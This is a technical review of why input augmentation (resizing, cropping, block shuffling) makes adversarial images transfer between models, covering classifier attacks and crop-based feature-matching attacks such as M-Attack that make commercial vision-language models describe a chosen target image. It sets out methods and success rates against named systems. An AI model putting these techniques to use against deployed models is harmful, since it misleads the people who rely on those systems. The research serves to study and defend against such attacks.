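# Why input augmentation improves adversarial transfer, and whether the explanation holds for multimodal encoders

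## How augmentation enters a transfer attack

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with its pixels altered slightly, so that a neural network makes an error on it while a person notices little or nothing. No pixel may change by more than the perturbation budget, ε, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute which change in each pixel raises the network's error, and then succeeds almost every time. Many deployed systems have secret weights, which a transfer attack works around. The attacker builds the image on a *surrogate*, a model whose gradients are available, and submits it to a *victim*, a model that played no part in the construction.

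Adversarial images often fail to transfer to other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared published attacks under one protocol, building the images on ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, with ε at 16. The plain iterative attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6% on ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For a classifier, ASR is the share of adversarial images that the victim assigns to a wrong class. Input augmentation, which randomly resizes, shifts or crops the image before each gradient computation, raises the ASR on victims, often by a large margin. Researchers disagree about why it works.

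### From one gradient to an expected loss

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the surrogate and $L$ the classification loss, which is high when the surrogate's answer is wrong. The standard attack starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Taking its sign discards the magnitude, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount α. Clipping then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Many versions add momentum by taking the sign of a running sum of gradients instead of the sign of the latest one.

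Augmentation changes only what goes into the surrogate. At each step the attacker draws a random transformation $T$ from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, applies it to the current image, and differentiates the loss of the transformed copy, or *view*, with respect to the untransformed pixels. The procedure now climbs a different objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(T(x+\delta)), y)\big].$$

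Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and the expectation is an average over all the transformations that $\mathcal{D}$ can produce.

Before objectives of this kind were used for transfer, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used one in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make images and objects that would keep fooling one known classifier as the camera moved and the light changed. They 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial texture, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They had the classifier's weights throughout, so the attack did not need to transfer to an unseen model. To estimate the gradient of the expected loss, they sampled random transformations during the optimisation, averaging over batches of 40 views for the 3D objects.

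Most early transfer attacks used fewer views per step. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) draws one, and lists the lack of an expectation over $T$ among the differences between its method and that of Athalye and colleagues. The gradient from a single random draw of $T$ is still an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the objective above, though it may be far from the true value. Averaging the gradients of $N$ views within a step reduces the variance by a factor of $N$ if their errors are uncorrelated, and by less if they are positively correlated.

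The sign function complicates this a little, because the sign of a noisy gradient is not, on average, the sign of the true gradient. Over many steps, a pixel's updates add up if its gradient keeps the same sign from view to view, and largely cancel if the sign keeps flipping. An attack with one view per step therefore averages over views, but it does so across steps, while the image is changing.

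The same formula can also be read with the transformation as part of the model. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) defines a transformation as loss-preserving if it leaves the surrogate's loss roughly unchanged, and treats $f'(x) = f(T(x))$ as a new model derived from the old one, which it calls "model augmentation". Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, similarly describe $N$ views as an implicit ensemble of $N$ models. This view is appealing because images built on several real surrogates at once transfer better than images built on one. But the members of the implicit ensemble share all their weights, so Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between them to the transformation and to how the surrogate's early layers encode it.

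### The main families of transformation

Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding method scales the image to a random size and places it at a random offset within a border of zeros. Translation methods average the gradient over shifted copies of the image. If a small shift of the image only shifts its gradient, this averaging amounts to blurring a single gradient, so *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) computes one gradient and convolves it with a fixed kernel. Scaling methods average the gradient over copies of the image whose pixel values are multiplied by different factors.

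Later methods change the image more heavily. Among block-wise methods, which cut the image into pieces, one shuffles and rotates the pieces and another applies a different transformation to each. Frequency-domain methods convert the image into its component frequencies, rescale these at random with added noise, and convert it back. A random crop keeps one rectangle of the image and enlarges it to full size. Attacks on vision-language models rely on crop-based augmentations.

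Wang and colleagues give success rates for most of these families, in each case with momentum and with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| + resize and pad | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| + translation | 57.9% | 15.3% |
| + scaling | 70.2% | 24.5% |
| + frequency-domain change | 88.8% | 50.7% |
| + block shuffle and rotation | 96.8% | 54.3% |

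Translation gains almost nothing on these two victims, but it does help against defended models. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model before classification, it raised success from 13.3% to 32.3%. An explanation of why augmentation helps therefore has to account for transformations that help on only some victims. The ranking also calls for some caution because methods differ in how many views they average per step. Liu and colleagues point out that a better score may come from the larger number of views as well as from the better transformation.

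### The resize-and-pad experiment

Earlier results had shown that attacks that take many small steps fool the surrogate more often than one-step attacks do, but fool victim models less often. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, for instance, the one-step attack fooled Inception-v4 on 23.5% of images and the iterative attack on 14.8%. Xie and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, comparing it to a network that memorises its training set, and applied the usual remedy, data augmentation.

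The test set held 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven networks classified correctly. In the single-surrogate tests, the four networks with ordinary training took turns as the surrogate, while the three whose training had included adversarial images served only as victims. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 15 on a 0–255 scale. At each step, with probability one half, it enlarged the image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330 and padded it to 330. Otherwise it left the image unchanged. A run took about 18 steps at these settings, so it used only about nine transformed views on average.

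Resizing and padding the input made attacks transfer much better. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 53.8% on Inception-v3 and from 17.2% to 49.0% on Inception-v4, while staying at 99% on the surrogate. Combining augmentation with momentum raised success on Inception-v3 to 78.9%, compared with 50.1% for momentum alone. Gains were smaller on adversarially trained victims, where success rates rose from 2.8–5.4% to 6.9–13.0%. Rotation and flipping also improved transfer, but less than resizing with padding.

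In an attack that used six networks as surrogates and held out a seventh, Inception-v3, augmentation raised success on the held-out network from 43.7% to 69.9% but lowered success on the surrogates from 96.6% to 88.9%. Both effects grew as the probability of transformation increased.

The paper's main result was an average success rate of 73.0% against six entries from a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, 6.6 points above the 66.4% of the competition's winning attack. Three of the six were networks that also served as surrogates. On the other three, the average rose by about 15 points, from about 36% to about 51%. The largest rise, from 45.7% to 69.8%, came against a defence that itself resizes and pads its input at random, and the smallest, from 14.9% to 20.0%, came against one that removes noise with a separate network. Part of the improvement may therefore be robustness to one particular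 transformation, which was the goal of Athalye and colleagues, rather than broader transfer.

Xie and colleagues were motivated by overfitting, but they ended with a different hypothesis. Networks trained on the same data may have similar decision boundaries, and an image that stays adversarial under small transformations may lie in a region that several networks misclassify. They left testing this to future work.

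### Contrastive encoders and feature matching

The classifiers in these experiments choose from a fixed list of labels. Contrastive encoders have no such list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that each output a vector, the embedding, in a common space. Training uses large batches of images with their captions. For image $i$ with embedding $u_i$, and captions with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the loss is

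$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant; a matching term runs from captions to images. Minimising it moves each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. The resulting embedding reflects whatever in a picture helps to tell its caption from the rest.

A vision-language model connects such an encoder to a language model through a trained adapter, which converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take as input. In LLaVA, an open model, the adapter is a small network that maps each image patch's vector into the language model's word embedding space. The language model processes the resulting vectors alongside the words of the user's question, so an error in the encoder's output can affect the written answer even if the text of the question is unchanged.

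An attack on such a system has no class label whose loss it could raise. Feature matching replaces the label with a second picture, the target image, and changes the source image until the two embeddings agree:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\big).$$

The attacker hopes the victim model will then describe the source image as if it showed the content of the target image. This is a much stricter criterion than the one used by Xie and colleagues, who counted any wrong label as a success, so the success rates from the two settings are not comparable.

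Augmentation can now enter twice, through a source-side crop and a target-side crop. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) writes the matching objective as an expectation over both crops. The source-side crop changes which pixels receive the update, while the target-side crop changes the embedding that the update targets.

### M-Attack

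*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, the standard crop-based example. At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop covering between half and all of the source image and enlarges it to full size. It computes the cosine similarity between the crop's embedding and that of the target image, which it may crop in the same way, averages the result over three CLIP encoders, and takes a sign-gradient step. On 100 images with ε at 16, M-Attack succeeded on 95% with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AttackVLM, an earlier feature-matching method that used one encoder at a time and no crops, succeeded on at most 2% with each of the three models. Zhao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later measured M-Attack's success rate at 40% on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and 85% on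 Claude Sonnet 5.5. They think one pair of crops per step gives a poor estimate of both expectations.

The victim model captions the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score is above 0.3. This threshold is lenient, since the language model is instructed to give scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but aren't highly similar. In a larger run on 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 39.9% at 0.6 and 5.6% at 0.9.

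Li and colleagues therefore added a keyword matching rate. People label each target image with several keywords, and a language model counts how many appear, literally or in meaning, in the victim model's description of the adversarial image. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded 82% of the time when a quarter of the keywords had to match, 54% when half did and 13% when all did. The description therefore usually has the right subject but incomplete details. Zhao and colleagues kept the protocol but used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, so small differences between the two papers' figures mean little.

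### Four explanations and what each predicts

If attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the surrogate, a long attack on one model eventually exploits peculiarities of that model's weights, and random augmentation of the input makes those peculiarities harder to exploit. In that case, without augmentation, success on victim models should peak and then decline as the attack takes more steps, even while the surrogate's loss keeps rising. Augmentation should delay the decline.

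According to the flatness account, augmented attacks end in regions where small changes to the adversarial image barely change the loss. A victim model whose loss surface differs slightly from the surrogate's would therefore still make the error. If so, any method that reaches an equally flat region should transfer equally well, even if it never transforms the image.

According to the third explanation, combining gradients from several views removes noise from the direction of each step. With the distribution of transformations held fixed, more views per step should raise transfer until the average settles. (The gain that Xie and colleagues obtained from a single view per step, which adds gradient variance over views, is awkward for this account.)

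The remaining candidate explanation is that transformations disrupt patterns that only the surrogate responds to and preserve features that many models share. The benefit should then depend on the pair of models. For the same set of images, augmentation should improve transfer a lot to a victim that uses the surrogate's features and very little to one that uses other features, even though the flatness around each image and the gradients that produced it are identical for both.

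## Explanation one: less overfitting to the surrogate

### The analogy with training

A network overfits when further training improves its answers on the training examples but not on new ones. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* applies this idea to transfer by comparing an attack to training. Training adjusts a network's weights while the data stay fixed, and an attack adjusts an image's pixels while the network stays fixed, so the perturbation corresponds to the trained weights, the surrogates to the training data, and the victims to the test data. An attack on a single surrogate is like training on a single example and would be expected to transfer poorly.

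If the analogy holds, remedies for overfitting should work for attacks too. A larger training set corresponds to more surrogates, but training extra networks takes a lot of compute. Model augmentation avoids this training by treating $f(T(x))$ as a new network, $f'(x)$. For example, if $T$ halves every pixel value, $f'$ is equivalent to $f$ with its first-layer weights halved, because the first layer multiplies pixels by weights.

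The new network is a useful stand-in for a victim only if it still classifies ordinary images about as well as $f$ does, so the transformation has to preserve the loss. To check this for scaling, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss of four networks. The loss stayed nearly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. Their attack averages over five copies scaled by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the darkest copy falls slightly below the range they tested.

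Their definition requires $T$ to preserve the loss on every possible input, which is too strict for the method to work. If $T$ also preserved the loss on adversarial images, any image that fooled $f$ would already fool $f'$, and the extra network would add no constraint. Augmentation can help only if $f'$ agrees with $f$ on ordinary photographs and disagrees with it on some adversarial images. Such transformations exist, since several defences resize, pad or compress an image to weaken an adversarial perturbation while leaving the content recognisable. The scaling test used unaltered photographs, so it checks only whether the networks agree on those.

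### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, developed the analogy into a theory of attacks that use several surrogates. They treat networks as random draws from a distribution over weights $\theta$, and in the main version of the theory surrogates and victims come from the same distribution. An adversarial image $x$ with correct label $y$ then has two losses:

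$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f(\theta; x), y)\big], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(\theta_i; x), y).$$

$L_P$ is the average loss over all networks, and $L_E$ is the average over the attacker's $N$ surrogates. The attacker can maximise only $L_E$. If $x^*$ is the image within the perturbation budget that maximises $L_P$, the transferability error of $x$ is the amount by which it falls short:

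$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x).$$

Adding and subtracting the surrogate losses gives

$$TE(x) = \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*) - L_E(x)\big] + \big[L_E(x) - L_P(x)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $x$ maximises $L_E$. Each outer bracket is at most the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ over all images, so the transferability error is at most twice that gap. Learning theory bounds the error of a trained network in the same way.

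When $\ell$ is the squared error, the transferability error also splits exactly. Writing $\bar f(x)$ for the average output over all networks,

$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f(x) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\, f(\theta; x)}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

Vulnerability is high when the networks are far from the correct answer on average, and diversity is high when their outputs on $x$ disagree. $L_P(x^*)$ is a constant, so increasing either term lowers the error. Both terms average over the population of networks, but Yao and colleagues treat the surrogates as a sample from that population and conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

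Greater diversity in this sense raises the expected loss, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the attack fools more victims. Suppose the correct output is 1. If every network outputs −1, vulnerability is 4 and diversity is 0. If half of them output −3 and the other half output 1, the average is still −1 and vulnerability is still 4, but diversity is now 4. The transferability error has fallen by 4, even though half the networks now give the right answer, when before they were all wrong.

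Diversity also made little difference in the experiments. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks for each of three datasets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), varying the architecture, the transformation of the training images and the strength of regularisation. They used these networks as surrogates and tested the resulting adversarial images on a separately trained ResNet-18. As the attack progressed, the variance of the surrogates' predictions stayed about ten times smaller than the loss. When they gradually enlarged the ensemble to 18 surrogates, the attack's success kept rising. On CIFAR-10, success rose even where diversity fell, and diversity was about a hundredth of vulnerability. Adding surrogates clearly helped, but these results are little evidence that diversity was the reason.

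### The complexity bound

A second result limits the transferability error without requiring squared loss. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$TE(x) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$.

$\mathcal{R}_N$ measures complexity. Suppose we toss a coin for each surrogate, then look for one image that has a high loss on the surrogates that got heads and a low loss on those that got tails. $\mathcal{R}_N$ is how well the best image does this, averaged over the coin tosses. If it is large, an image can be fitted to the peculiarities of an arbitrary subset of surrogates, which is the attack's equivalent of memorising random labels. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that $\mathcal{R}_N$ has an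 upper bound that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The Hellinger integral, $H_\alpha$, measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on one another, and equals 1 if they are independent. Ordinary learning theory assumes independent training examples, but surrogates usually learn similar tasks from similar data, so Yao and colleagues needed a bound that allows for dependence. The bound is tightest when there are many surrogates and they are simple and independent.

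The bound indicates the direction of the effect, but its numerical value is of little use. Even with independent surrogates and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone exceeds $\beta$ unless there are more than 90 surrogates. With fewer, the bound doesn't rule out any transferability error.

Results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with the preference for simple surrogates. They ran their augmentation method with 21 views per step on two surrogates of the same family, ResNet-18 and the much deeper ResNet-101. Images built on ResNet-18 transferred better to seven of the victims, including two transformers. We would expect this from the complexity term, but depth is only a rough proxy for complexity, and Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the early layers instead.

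### Whether views count as models

All of this concerns surrogates with different weights. The theorem does not cover input augmentation, which produces many views but only one set of weights. The bound requires that any combination of weights among the surrogates could also have occurred if the attacker had drawn each surrogate independently. Independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never produce the same weights twice, but $N$ views of one surrogate always have identical weights, so the condition fails however many views are added.

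If we instead hold the surrogate fixed and vary only the transformation, the views are independent of one another and the theorem applies again, but to the population of transformed copies of the surrogate. It then limits how far the finished image falls short on the same network under new random transformations. Athalye and colleagues wanted this kind of robustness for their turtle. The theorem implies nothing about a network with other weights unless victims differ from the surrogate in roughly the way the transformed copies do.

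Liu and colleagues try to identify when that is likely. They divide the surrogate into its early layers $h$ and the remainder $g$, so its output for each view is $g(h(T(x)))$. Two views that look quite different can still produce almost the same response in $h$, which makes their gradients largely redundant. If the responses differ only in ways specific to this $h$, the attack may still overfit. Liu and colleagues therefore look for transformations whose effects on the early layers of a convolutional network also appear in those of a vision transformer. With this requirement, the explanation depends on features that the models share as well as on the number and variety of views.

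### More varied views

If views do act as extra models, more varied views should improve transfer. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, proposed this as a general rule, provided that the transformation preserves the image's meaning. To test it, they used LPIPS to measure how much each of several published methods changes an image. LPIPS adds up the distances between the features that a small classifier computes for the original and transformed images. The researchers then compared each method's average LPIPS over 1,000 images with its attack success rate on Inception-v3, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

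Translation changed the images least and had the lowest success rate, 57.4%. Scaling had a distance of 0.48 and a success rate of 79.3%. Admix, which scales the image and blends in a faint picture from another category, had a distance of 0.73 and a success rate of 83.6%.

The trend is suggestive, but LPIPS as used here does not measure variety, because it compares each view with the original image and not with the other views. A transformation that always inverted the colours would give a large LPIPS distance with no variety among the views. Part of the trend could also come from the number of views per step, which was one for resizing and padding, five for scaling and fifteen for Admix.

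Two of the paper's other results do not fit the trend. The frequency-domain method changed images less than resizing and padding did (a distance of 0.34 against 0.43), yet it transferred best among the older methods in most comparisons. When the surrogate was a transformer, resizing and padding transferred better than Admix, which changes images far more and averages fifteen times as many views.

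The Structure Invariant Attack, which Wang, Zhang and Zhang built on their rule, provides better evidence for variety. It cuts the image into a three-by-three grid and applies a randomly chosen transformation to each block, leaving the blocks in place to preserve the image's overall structure. It transferred clearly better than the frequency-domain method to both convolutional and transformer victims. Both methods used 20 views per step, so the number of views cannot explain the difference. However, the new attack's transformations are different as well as more varied, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

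Other studies found that more variety does not always help. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, some methods that average over many views did no better than a simple method that averages over copies resized by different factors. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested sequences of transformations, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and nine other networks as victims. In three-step attacks, shuffling the image, rotating it and shuffling it again worked best. A sequence of three different operations (scaling, shuffling and rotation) did worst among the examples they show.

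Zhu and colleagues think that some combinations destroy information that a transferable attack needs. If so, transformations would again have to preserve the loss, since a network that can no longer recognise the image is a poor stand-in for a victim. Their demonstration uses only a handful of images, so it shows that exceptions to the rule exist but not how common they are.

### Surrogate fit and transfer in M-Attack

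If this explanation is right, an attack that fits the surrogate more closely can transfer worse. Classifier experiments often cannot show this clearly, because attacks fool the surrogate on almost every image with or without augmentation. Feature matching is scored by the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which still distinguishes between attacks well past the point where a classifier would misclassify the image.

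Li and colleagues used this score to compare ways of matching a source image to a target image. When they cropped neither image, the whole finished source image came closest to the target in the surrogates' embedding space, but the attack had the lowest success rate on the victim vision-language models. Attacks that cropped the source image ended with lower similarity but succeeded much more often. Li and colleagues conclude that changing the image through local crops helps prevent overfitting.

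This rules out one simple explanation of M-Attack, that crops help the attack find a better solution on the surrogates, because the cropped attack's solution has lower similarity on them. Part of that difference is expected, though, because Li and colleagues scored both attacks on whole images. Whole-image matching maximises that score directly, while the cropped attack maximises the similarity of parts of the images.

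The comparison also changes both the model and the score between "training" and "test". The score is the similarity of two embeddings on the surrogates, but a language model's rating of two captions on the victims. A whole-image attack could fail because its similarity does not carry over to other encoders, which would be overfitting in the sense of the analogy. It could also fail because high similarity, even in the victim's own encoder, does not make the victim's language model describe the target image's content. Measuring similarity on a CLIP encoder not used in the attack would help distinguish these two causes.

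Using several encoders also mattered in M-Attack, as we would expect from the analogy. When Li and colleagues replaced the three encoders with one, success and keyword matching fell by about 40%. Running the attack for 200 more steps raised success by roughly 10% on Gemini and Claude. This continued rise with crops fits the overfitting explanation, under which augmentation should delay any decline in transfer. Yao and colleagues also saw a steady rise with up to 20 steps and no random views, but they used an ensemble of surrogates, which should itself reduce overfitting. Their result therefore does not contradict the explanation.

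### Surrogate fit and transfer in image–caption attacks

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found a similar mismatch in attacks on systems that match images with captions. The attacker alters the image slightly and replaces one word of the caption so that the system no longer pairs them. An attack succeeds if a match that ranked first no longer does. In preliminary trials, Ren and colleagues tried two elaborate losses from contrastive learning, which also compare the attacked pair with other pairs. These mainly raised success on the surrogate and did little or nothing for transfer.

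They then examined an earlier attack called SGA, which has three stages. It first changes the caption, then changes the image to move it away from the new caption, and finally changes the original caption again to move it away from the altered image. The surrogate was ALBEF, which processes image and text jointly, and the victim was a version of CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder.

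| Measure | SGA | SGA without the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Image–caption similarity on ALBEF (lower is a better fit) | −0.093 | −0.083 |
| Success on CLIP, finding the caption for an image | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| Success on CLIP, finding the image for a caption | 44.1% | 48.3% |

The extra stage improved the attack's fit to the surrogate but reduced its success on the victim. Ren and colleagues call this overfitting and drop the stage from their own attack, SimVLA. The comparison is cleaner than M-Attack's because only one stage changes and the attack tries to separate an image from its caption on both models. However, the effect is modest, and the table covers only one pair of models.

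It also concerns words more than pixels. The last stage rewrites the caption, not the image, and most of the transfer in this setting comes from the caption. Changing just the image with the standard iterative attack, at an ε of only 2, succeeded in 8.3% of caption retrievals on CLIP, while changing just one word of the caption succeeded in 29.2%. The same caption attack succeeded in only 11.6% on ALBEF, the model it was built on. An attack that does better on the victim than on its surrogate has not obviously overfitted. CLIP may simply be easier to mislead with a changed word. If so, removing a text stage could affect transfer for reasons that don't apply to image augmentation.

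The full SimVLA attack shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Its success rate on ALBEF was 94.8%, compared with 97.1% for the best earlier attack, while its success rate on CLIP was 52.5%, compared with 37.8%. But SimVLA also chooses words by their relation to the image and uses an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, so its slightly worse fit to the surrogate may not be why it transferred better.

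### What the word leaves open

M-Attack and SGA both show that an attack can score better on the surrogate but do worse on the victim. This pattern can fairly be called overfitting, but the term covers any attack that works on its surrogate and fails elsewhere, whatever the cause. Explaining the gap requires showing what in the perturbation depends only on the surrogate, and why resizing or cropping the image removes it.

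The analogy is especially weak on the second part. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the source-side crop with colour jitter, which randomly alters an image's colours. Success was far lower, although rotation and translation did reasonably well. Colour jitter supplies a new view at every step, as cropping does, and probably changes the encoder's output less, so by the reasoning behind model augmentation it should have worked well. The analogy alone doesn't explain the failure, but gradient directions peculiar to the surrogate could, as could the flatness of the loss around the finished image. Researchers have also proposed flatness as the reason some trained networks generalise better than others.

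## Explanation two: flatter regions of the loss

Many researchers believe that a trained network generalises better if its weights lie at a flat minimum, where changing them slightly barely raises the loss. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that the loss surface on test data is roughly a slightly shifted copy of the surface on training data, and a small shift changes the loss less where the surface is flat. An attack looks for a maximum instead, and the shift is the difference between the surrogate's loss surface and the victim's.

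The claim that flatter minima help trained networks generalise is disputed. Fan and colleagues cite one study of networks that have sharp minima but still do well on test data, and another that found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation, particularly in large networks. The claim that flatness helps adversarial examples transfer therefore needs its own evidence.

### What averaging does to a peak

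Suppose the attacker adds random noise $\eta$ to the image before computing the loss. The noise in each pixel is independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is small,

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)^\top \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H(x)\,\eta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because positive and negative noise cancel. It also removes everything in the last term except the diagonal of $H$, because the noise in different pixels is independent. This leaves

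$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\eta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x).$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The loss curves downwards at a peak, so the trace is negative there, and it is more negative at a sharper peak. Maximising the average loss can therefore favour a slightly lower peak if it is flatter. For example, suppose one peak has height 10 and trace −40, and another has height 9 and trace −4. At a noise variance of 0.1, the first has an average loss of 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8.0 and the second has 9 − 0.05 × 4 = 8.8. Adding noise therefore makes the second peak better for the attack, even though the first is higher.

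A lower, flatter peak would also explain why M-Attack's source-side crops reduced its fit to the surrogates but raised its success on victims. The overfitting explanation predicts the same result, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

So far this concerns noise in the image, and an attacker cares about a different model. The two are equivalent if the victim's loss surface is the surrogate's surface displaced by a small random vector, since averaging over displacements is then the same as averaging over $\eta$. Real models also differ in where their peaks are, how high they are and what shape they have. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) allows for some of this by approximating the loss of each model $i$ around that model's own nearest optimum, $p_i$:

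$$L_i(x) \approx L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i).$$

The drop in loss from its peak depends on the curvature and the squared distance to the optimum. Flatness can only partly compensate for a distance between the models' optima. If the distance doubles, the curvature has to fall to a quarter to keep the same loss.

Using the Hessian also raises a technical problem. ResNets and many other classifiers are piecewise linear functions of the pixels up to the final softmax. Within each linear piece the cross-entropy loss is convex, so the Hessian's trace is never negative. The downward curvature of a peak comes from the joins between pieces, where the Hessian does not exist. The derivation still works as a rough guide if $H$ stands for the average curvature over a distance that spans many pieces. Flatness then has to be measured over a neighbourhood, and the result depends on its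 size.

### Several kinds of flatness

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, put the competing definitions into one scheme. Let $B_\xi(x)$ be the set of images that differ from $x$ by at most $\xi$ in any pixel. The worst-case and average-case flatness of order $n$ are

$$\max_{x' \in B_\xi(x)} \big\|\nabla^n L(x') - \nabla^n L(x)\big\|_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x' \in B_\xi(x)} \big\|\nabla^n L(x') - \nabla^n L(x)\big\|_2 .$$

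Order zero compares values of the loss, and order one compares its gradients. Smaller values mean a flatter surface.

Different attacks use different measures of flatness. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, maximises the lowest loss in the neighbourhood of the image. At each step it searches for the nearby change that most weakens the attack, then computes the gradient at that weakened image. Penalising gradient norm (PGN), introduced in 2023, subtracts a multiple of the gradient's size from the loss. Two lesser-known methods, FEM and APP, maximise the average loss under uniform noise, which is the objective in the derivation above.

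These differences matter because a finished adversarial image usually lies at the edge of the perturbation budget, where the loss may still be rising. To first order, the lowest loss within $\xi$ of the image is $L(x) - \xi\|\nabla L(x)\|_1$, so RAP penalises slope as well as curvature. Averaging over symmetric noise does not penalise slope, because the linear term cancels. An augmented attack could therefore end at a point where the loss is steep but linear, which is flat as measured by the trace but sharp as measured by RAP.

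Qiu and colleagues' measures all ignore how high the loss is, so an image surrounded by uniformly low loss would count as perfectly flat even though it would fool no model. The measures also depend on the scale of the network's outputs. Doubling the weights of the last layer changes the loss and its slope without changing any predicted label. Flatness is therefore easiest to compare between attacks on the same surrogate.

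Researchers disagree about which kind of flatness matters. Qiu and colleagues conclude that zeroth-order average-case flatness is the main source of transfer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) objects that zeroth-order methods may miss regions that are truly flat. The flatness explanation is hard to refute while its supporters measure different quantities, because they can always attribute a negative result to the choice of measure.

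### Seeking flatness without transforming the image

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (Long, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks that seek flat regions but never resize or crop the image. Its own method, NHTR, penalises curvature directly. The experiments used 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, with ε at 16 and ten steps. The table gives the average success rate over five victim models, two of which are transformers for every surrogate.

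| Attack | Inception-v3 as surrogate | ResNet-101 as surrogate | ViT as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 31.2% | 29.9% | 41.3% |
| RAP | 53.8% | 62.9% | 58.3% |
| PGN | 64.1% | 69.3% | 62.9% |
| NHTR | 69.7% | 78.8% | 67.8% |

The gains are large and appear with every surrogate. They are as big as those from many input transformations, so transforming the image is not the only way to improve transfer.

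It is less clear that flatness produced them. At each step, NHTR samples 20 nearby images and computes three gradients for each, while the momentum attack computes only one gradient. Averaging that many gradients also gives a steadier direction, which is the third explanation. The way NHTR penalises curvature makes the two explanations especially hard to separate. Long and colleagues estimate curvature by comparing the loss at a point with the loss at one point on each side of it. When they add this penalty to the loss, the objective simplifies to a weighted average of the loss at the three points. A curvature penalty is therefore another form of averaging, as the derivation above suggests.

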